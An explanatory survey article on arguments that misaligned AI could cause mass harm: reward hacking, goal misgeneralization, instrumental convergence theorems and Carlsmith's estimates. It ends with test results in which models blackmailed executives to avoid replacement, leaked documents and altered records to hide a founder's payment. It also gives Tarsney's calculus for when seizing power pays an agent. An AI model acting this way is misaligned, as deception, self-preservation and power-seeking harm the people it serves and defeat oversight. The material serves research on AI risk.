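# How AI systems with divergent values could cause mass harm: the scenarios and the arguments behind them

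## What divergent values, conflict and catastrophe mean

Many writers, from novelists to computer scientists, have described artificial intelligence (AI) causing mass deaths because it favours outcomes that people do not want. In some scenarios, AI systems seize power, fight humanity or each other, or strike a deal that excludes people. In others, states that rely on AI go to war, or people are displaced gradually and without violence. AI systems already act with some independence, so the subject is no longer purely speculative. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI systems trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

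An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person, company or state it acts for. An AI's values are the outcomes or rules that its behaviour consistently favours, and using the word doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Holden Karnofsky illustrates this with the chess program Deep Blue in *Why Would AI “Aim” To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes. Deep Blue doesn't want anything, but it aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out where each possible move leads and picks the moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate.

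### How training gives a system values

Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had built it in, but nobody writes out the values of a modern language model that way. Developers first pre-train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this teaches the network to imitate characters, because continuing a story about a jealous colleague requires some model of jealousy. In post-training, developers then give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and reinforce the answers they like. On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

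Developers try to choose a model's character. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written description of the values it intends, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Showing a model good behaviour is a weak way of teaching it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model in fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or sabotage, or to frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised users on the users' own dilemmas, worked just as well and generalised better to a broader test.

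Training can also produce values that nobody intended. The simplest cause is a bad reward. Developers cannot directly score what they really want, so they score a proxy for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In Karnofsky's example in Cold Takes, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

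Human graders are a proxy too. Karnofsky compares two rules that a model might learn: answer honestly, or give whatever answer the judge will think correct. Both score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong, so over a long training run the reward favours it. One could object that honesty is simpler and therefore easier to learn. Karnofsky replies that honesty on open-ended questions is not simple, and that a capable enough system would find the complicated rule worth learning. His reply depends on the assumption, stated openly in Cold Takes, that the system will learn whichever rule performs best.

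An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that gave 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. It behaved as if it were maximising a different reward function from the one its designers intended, although the two had matched perfectly throughout training. The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

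Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the scenarios about power. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. In a maze with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It behaved as if keys were worth having for their own sake, although their only use was to open chests.

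These results are the reason for defining an AI's values by its behaviour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) instead equates an AI's values with the objective function that people program. The coin agent's objective function rewarded it for getting coins, but it learned to run right.

How much such examples reveal about a system's insides is another question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) contains the caution that the cases known at the time conclusively showed only systems acting as though they had the wrong goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got somewhat further. They took several saved stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained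 on invented documents in which its grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards one coding style while its user or developer prefers the opposite. The other copy trained on the reverse. The measure was simple subtraction:

grader gap = how often the style appears when the model believes the grader likes it − how often it appears when the model believes the grader dislikes it

A model that ignored both the grader and the rival authority would score about zero. The gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed comparatively flat. So the model's belief about its grader was helping to cause its behaviour, a claim that couldn't be made about the agent and the coin. However, the result comes from unfinished versions of one model and mostly from harmless preferences about code.

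A model can also generalise values from narrow training to unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including some asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this difference by what the examples suggest about the assistant's character, since someone who inserts vulnerabilities unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is following instructions. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting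 behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which makes it a poor model of an AI with a plan.

### Whose values diverge

Values diverge when they rank outcomes differently. An AI is misaligned when its values differ from those its developers or users intended. On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard example of divergence between AI and humans, in which a system wants many paperclips to exist in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing.

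AI systems can also diverge from one another, even when they start out identical. As a check on their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of one openly available model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favored the authority it was trained to please over the other two.

The remaining case can occur even when training succeeds. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents which serve their principals faithfully can still come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Their mildest example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gets what they wanted, but other diners find every restaurant full. Agents serving rival governments could come into conflict in the same way.

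Suppose a government orders an AI system to carry out a massacre, and the system obeys. Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and sets aside the problem of working out what is right. By that standard the system is aligned with the government, but their values still diverge from those of the people they kill.

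LaCroix asks for whom a system is aligned and counts the people it affects among its principals. On this view, a system that works flawlessly for one group at the expense of another is misaligned. The disagreement is partly about words, but the narrower usage has the practical advantage of separating two problems that need different fixes. More reliable obedience would fix a system that ignores its principal, but it would make this one deadlier. If the developer had trained the system to refuse such orders and it obeyed anyway, the developer could fairly call it misaligned with the company, though not with the government. If the system refused, it would be misaligned with the government, but everyone on the list would benefit greatly.

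### Conflicts of interest and violent conflict

Much of the writing on AI uses "conflict" for war and also for rivalry in which nobody gets hurt, such as two firms competing for the same customers through price cuts, advertising and the occasional lawsuit. Hammond and colleagues apply it to any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash, that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. This includes lawsuits and overfishing. They cite a test in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. No model attacked another, but even the most advanced ones kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

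Violence needs a further explanation, because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Those divisions are the bargaining range. The two sides have a commitment problem when both prefer such a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it, perhaps because one will be much stronger in a year.

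### Grades of outcome

Writers disagree about where catastrophe begins. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, puts the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, but still allow recovery. "Affect" must mean more than "kill" here, because one of their historical examples, the 1918 influenza, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. Both works use "existential" for threats to humanity's long-term potential. Because that category includes both universal death and permanent subjection, it is clearer to name the outcomes separately.

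Mass casualties means deaths in the millions, which societies can survive. The 1918 influenza killed millions, but governments, farms and railways kept operating. Most European kingdoms survived even the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population.

In a civilisational collapse, the systems that feed, govern and supply large populations break down, but some people survive. Past collapses have all been regional. For example, the large Maya cities of the southern lowlands emptied around the ninth century, but millions of Maya people live in the region today. A collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds is possible in principle, but Grey and Segerie cite work that puts its probability extremely low.

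Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, and it need not kill anyone. Karnofsky's definition of defeat in Cold Takes covers AI systems that kill people and those that only contain them so that they cannot interfere. For example, a population could be well fed but unable to change anything through votes or protests. A takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes, would disempower people quickly. People could also disempower themselves gradually by handing over one decision after another until they had none left to make.

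Extinction is the death of every human being. It entails mass death and the end of human influence, but it does not require a takeover, since a war could in principle kill everyone while human governments were still in control.

### Scenarios, arguments and forecasts

A scenario is a concrete story of how events could unfold. Chin builds scenarios as chains that run from a hazard, such as a model with a dangerous capability, through an event to its consequences, so that people managing the risk can see where to intervene. Chin doesn't assign probabilities to these chains. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because each added step also has to happen.

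An argument gives reasons to expect a type of outcome, whatever the route, so showing that one scenario is far-fetched does not refute it. But its conclusion depends on its premises. Karnofsky concludes in Cold Takes that disaster is likely by default if companies race to build very powerful systems by trial and error and take no specific countermeasures. Companies now take countermeasures, including the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, so applying his conclusion to 2026 requires the further premise that these countermeasures will not be good enough.

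A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen, usually by some date. Karnofsky mentions estimates of the risk from misaligned AI that range from about 1% to about 99%. Because the estimates vary so widely, the premises behind them matter more than the numbers.

### Origins, and AI in December 2026

Fiction has long featured machines that turn on their makers. The modern argument draws on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of many different designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The second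 claim is called instrumental convergence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), named for AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, brought both claims to a wide public.

No AI system is superintelligent as of December 2026. The best ones work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Some arguments that AI could cause mass harm don't assume superintelligence. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that systems no more able than a capable human could defeat humanity through their numbers, once people had deployed enough copies of them throughout the economy.

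## Why AI systems with different goals might seek power over people

Even if AI systems could defeat humanity, they would need a reason to try. The best-known answer is that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to take it from people. The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI agents capable enough to compete with humans for power.
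2. An agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable agent may have goals that nobody intended.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power.
4. Some capable agents will therefore seek power at human expense, and they will get it.

Philosophers have argued most about the "therefore" in premise 4, because an agent might never pursue something that would be useful to it. Whether the agents would succeed in gaining power is a separate question, which depends on their numbers, their resources and human defences.

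### Capable agents and goals of any kind

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to foresee what they could do with power over people. Companies have a motive to build such systems because one that carries out complex plans alone can replace expensive labour. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether companies would need them, since collections of specialised tools might do the same work. That doubt is weaker now that AI agents finish day-long software tasks by themselves.

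Some writers defend the worry with an analogy to chimpanzees. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers shape the systems they build. He still accepts the analogy's distinction between an accident and an opponent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to evade the people cleaning it up, as a hostile AI system might.

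Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to another goal. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. A better program for this game is better at losing. It doesn't start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even if it learns what people mean by "good".

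The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, as Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers. For instance, training on human writing might tie a language model's competence to roughly human values. So the thesis implies that a smart enough machine isn't guaranteed to be good, but not that bad goals are likely. The reason to expect bad goals is the evidence that training can produce them, as it did in the coin game.

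### Counting goals

Premise 3 is the claim of instrumental convergence. Karnofsky's example in Cold Takes is an assistant with a web browser and instructions to buy a great television for a great price. It could haggle, mislead a seller or exploit a security hole without malice, simply because it calculated that doing so would help it make the purchase. Having more money, having more access and staying switched on would help with this task and most others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that survival, resources, information and self-improvement can all count as forms of power.

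For example, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door lets the agent choose among B, C and D. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we have no reason to favour any ranking of the four outcomes, so the probability that it likes A best is 1/4. The probability that it likes one of the others best, and so goes right, is 3/4. With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability that it goes right is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

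If A is being switched off, the agent does better by staying on under three in four of these random goals. It goes right because the outcome it likes best is probably there, so it doesn't need to value its own existence or having options.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this kind of counting to prove theorems. The theorems concern a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states (possibly with some randomness), and a reward for each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning no other way of acting would earn it more reward.

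The proof doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely. It starts with any assignment of rewards to states and covers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Whenever a shuffle makes A the best outcome, swapping the rewards of A and B gives another shuffle in which the agent should go right. Each shuffle that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, so at least half of the shuffles favour right, whatever the starting rewards. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. The proof works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

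They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best total reward from that state on − reward for the state itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If every reward in the two-door example is a random number between 0 and 1, the room on the left has power 1/2, the average value of A. The room on the right has power 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

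How much the agent values future rewards matters a great deal. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward for the next state, so when rewards are random, neither door is more likely to be better. The theorem on avoiding shutdown covers the opposite extreme, agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues apply it to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. Going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), later raised the guaranteed share of such reward functions from one half to three-quarters, the figure in the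 two-door example, for a small environment with a shutdown state.

The theorems assume that an agent is optimal and observes its whole environment, but trained systems are rarely optimal and observe only part of the world in real tasks. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they have not proved it. They only conjecture the step that matters most for human safety, that patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they add that nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. They also point out that designers do not choose rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones.

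### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith included the power-seeking step in a longer argument about what could happen by 2070, and gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. The table lists his estimates from April 2021, with the running product in the last column.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build agents with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
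| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than agents that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
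| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are one person's considered opinion, and he asked readers to treat them as very tentative.

His reasons hold up better than his figures. He put only 40% on the third premise because, although controlling the objectives of a trained system looked hard, training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release. On the fourth, he worried about the least careful developers and the pressure they would put on everyone else. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than losing control of the world. After a disaster on that scale, governments could recall products, pass laws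 or ban some systems.

Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled can set both to 100%. The probabilities of the remaining four then multiply to about 10%, so progress in AI capabilities would nearly double his original estimate even if views on alignment stayed the same.

Carlsmith lists some biases that could distort his estimate. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product. He also treats the figure as a lower bound, because AI could seize power in ways that don't satisfy all six premises. But the estimate could be too high because he discusses the subject mainly with people who already worry about it.

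### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth of Carlsmith's premises, and this is the support that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
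- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Agents have several goals at once, and a means to one can be a disaster for another. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing, whatever their chances of success. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without obliterating every competitor because they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

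Misalignment comes in degrees, so a misaligned agent may still have scruples about disempowering people. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad argues that an agent would cause catastrophe only if it gave human disempowerment far too little weight, or valued something else so much that enough of it outweighed the loss. He finds no existing example of a misgeneralised goal that comes close to this, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

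Thorstad's positive evidence comes from language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run its trials. When Thorstad put the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a modern AI needn't take instructions as literally as a badly programmed machine would, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own. The same model gave misaligned answers after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code, so an AI can presumably know what people consider right and still behave otherwise. Thorstad's point about degree still stands, because the misaligned answers served no plan to take power.

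### What random goals can and cannot predict

Thorstad has a separate set of objections to the theorems. Suppose that engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among these states but can never leave, and it does nothing there except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the two-door example, putting 100 such states behind the left door would make 100 out of every 103 random goals favour left.

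Either this would work, and the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it also undermines the original counting. If an agent would treat a hundred dull states much like one, the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Thorstad also questions why it matters what an agent would do if its values were shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without changing his character. The important question is which values a particular upbringing or training process is likely to produce. Turner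 and colleagues accept part of this, noting that counting every shuffle equally is a choice and that some may be more likely than others in practice.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) reaches a weaker result than Bostrom's, even allowing that an agent's desires might be random. Gallow finds that random desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later, but not towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost in an agent's planning and draws on the convergence literature for support, concedes that on Gallow's analysis the odds that such an agent acts to promote its own survival are no better than even.

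This seems to contradict the Pac-Man result, and part of the difference lies in how one represents being switched off. Turner and colleagues treat it as a single state that leads to no other. Tarsney instead argues that survival is valuable because a surviving agent could do nothing, and events would then unfold as if it had died, so survival gives it every prospect that death would and usually more. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. An idle machine that is still running is not quite the same as one that is off, since its operators may keep trying to shut it down and may treat the next machine differently as a result.

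The bias towards keeping options open that Gallow describes doesn't necessarily lead an AI to conquer people either. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Some critics dispute even the claim, which Gallow accepts, that an AI has reason to preserve its goals. The usual example is again the AI that wants paperclips. If someone changes it to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist the change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) replies that rationality only requires an agent to take the means to goals it has. Once the agent has changed its goal, it no longer has the old one, so rationality doesn't require it to pursue that goal. This may be right about what makes an agent irrational, but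 before the change the AI still wants paperclips and can foresee that there will be fewer, which seems to be enough reason to resist.

The claim that power promotes a goal depends on what "promote" means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two accounts, one on which promoting a goal means raising the probability that the agent achieves it, and one based on fit. He argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

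### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney thinks the convergence claim is partly right and tries to identify which part. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals are random in a loose sense, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

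If one option gives an agent every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the option with more lotteries. If that option expands the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

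Real choices are rarely that simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents would choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, with the rest equally likely. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which avoids it for certain instead of with probability 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Ranking either option as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of these choices.

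The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power. Whatever the agent wanted, absolute power would let it bring about any outcome it liked, so nothing could be better for it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts much more about agents with a real chance of near-total power than about agents in a world with many others, like the present human one, where pursuing power is dangerous and even the most powerful fall far short of total control.

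Whether an agent has reason to seize power depends heavily on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose total power is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth *q*. An attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is greater than *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the agent needs a better than 90% chance of success, but if *q* is 0.01, a 2% chance is enough.

The same calculation can include the scruples Thorstad describes. Suppose the agent dislikes what taking over would do to people by an amount *c*, so that success is worth only 1 − *c*. If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, even certain success is worth only 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should leave people in charge. A moderate concern for people can be enough to deter an agent that would do reasonably well under human control, but it may not deter one that would get almost nothing it wants.

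Tarsney's list of open questions adds two more conditions. The first is that the agents want different things and neither will give way, which he expects would often be the case. Otherwise, one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. If four friends all want mushrooms on a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for something else, all four have complete power over the order. The second condition is that the agent isn't averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney argues that someone who doesn't know the agent's values should think an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion. But developers aren't in that position, because they can train for the aversion. Carlsmith's third premise concerns whether that training works.

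### Objectives that judge only outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) derives catastrophe without mentioning power. It studies objectives that score an agent only by the final outcome, which it calls consequentialist. An objective that judges the actions themselves, such as one that rewards imitating a human, is deontological. Consequentialist objectives are tempting because a developer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

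Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of uninformed AI. The first is like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The best that such a policy can achieve is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The second is like a superintelligent robot that expertly maximises a goal containing no information about what people want, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average result of this kind is the "primordial value", which they expect to be far lower. They set a safety threshold between the two values and count any expected performance below it as catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is a worse result than an untrained policy could achieve, but it needn't involve any deaths.

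The theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. It is tiny when outcomes are very detailed. *D* measures the gap between the threshold and the results of maximising an arbitrary goal (their average plus half their standard deviation), and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The objective has to identify a great many good outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

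With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal score of 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have far more demanding cases in mind, such as an agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome is then a whole record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one could take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

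The conditions are strict. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, and the agent then finds the best possible policy for it. An outcome's value must be unrelated to whether the agent can attain it. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is bad also gives no information about how good any other outcome is. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's point about moral learning, since a system that knows it shouldn't poison one city can infer something about poisoning another. An extension allows perfect inference within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of inference to future work.

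The paper also describes the limits of its theorem. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It may behave as if it were, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem also doesn't cover an objective that designers keep updating as they watch the agent at work. Limited capability can even be an advantage. Under mild conditions, an agent held close to harmless default behaviour does better than the contemporary value, even with a crude objective.

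### The version of the claim that survives

These objections refute the claim that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would try to take over. An agent will not necessarily do what would be useful to it, and training does not select a system's goals at random.

An AI agent has a reason to take near-total power if it plans over long periods, wants outcomes that it is unlikely to get while people remain in charge, gives little weight to what happens to those people, and has a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of failure. This is true whether the agent wants paperclips, mathematical proofs or a high score from its grader, so developers cannot rule out the danger merely by checking that a system's goal sounds harmless.

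How often the conditions will hold depends on training and circumstances, so we can't work it out from theorems about random goals. Tarsney adds that the probability of seeking power needn't be high to matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so would be more than enough to worry about.

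## What tests and incidents show about the values of today's AI systems

An AI system has a lasting reason to take power from people only if it has goals that last beyond its current task and will act on them even when people object. Researchers have been testing language models for both traits since 2025, and in 2026 AI companies began publishing cases in which their own agents broke into computer systems, hid mistakes or switched off safety monitoring. There is now strong evidence that models sometimes act against people's wishes, but much weaker evidence that they do so to pursue a lasting goal.

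### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would show up as indifference.

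They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome got an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The fraction is the gap between the two outcomes divided by the noise in the answers. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a probability: a fraction of 0 gives 50%, and a fraction of 1 gives 84%. If these probabilities predict a model's choices well, the choices fit a single ranking.

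The fit was better for larger models, which also gave fewer contradictory answers, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce this kind of cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced it in less than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the rankings carry over to a different kind of question, though far from perfectly.

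Most people would reject some of these rankings. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The exchange rates need careful reading, however. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. Suppose the difference in *b* is 0.5. A model with an *a* of 1 would trade about 1.6 lives in one country for one in the other. A model with an *a* of 0.2, whose answers depend little on the number of lives, would appear to trade 12 for one. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives. The answers are also about imaginary situations, and they don't show that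 GPT-4o would let ten Americans die.

In their answers, larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power (power that depends on physical force), although some capable models were exceptions. But larger models also tended to dislike futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. This fits the prediction of instrumental convergence that agents will want to preserve their goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

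More capable models gave more similar rankings, perhaps because companies pre-train them on much the same text. Later training can still make their values differ. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

Models from different companies can behave differently in the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work for the fictional founder of a failed start-up, who wanted to hide a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide the evidence in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of 20. The same model can also help the founder in one run and act against him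 in another. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

### Acting against people's wishes

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to reach a goal or protect itself. Each model managed email at a fictional company. In one scenario it learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. In another, a supposed competitor asked it for confidential documents. The researchers gave the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, and varied whether the company was moving away from that goal and whether the model faced replacement. They ran each condition 100 times per model.

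| Model | Blackmail, facing replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, facing replacement only | Leaked documents, facing a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
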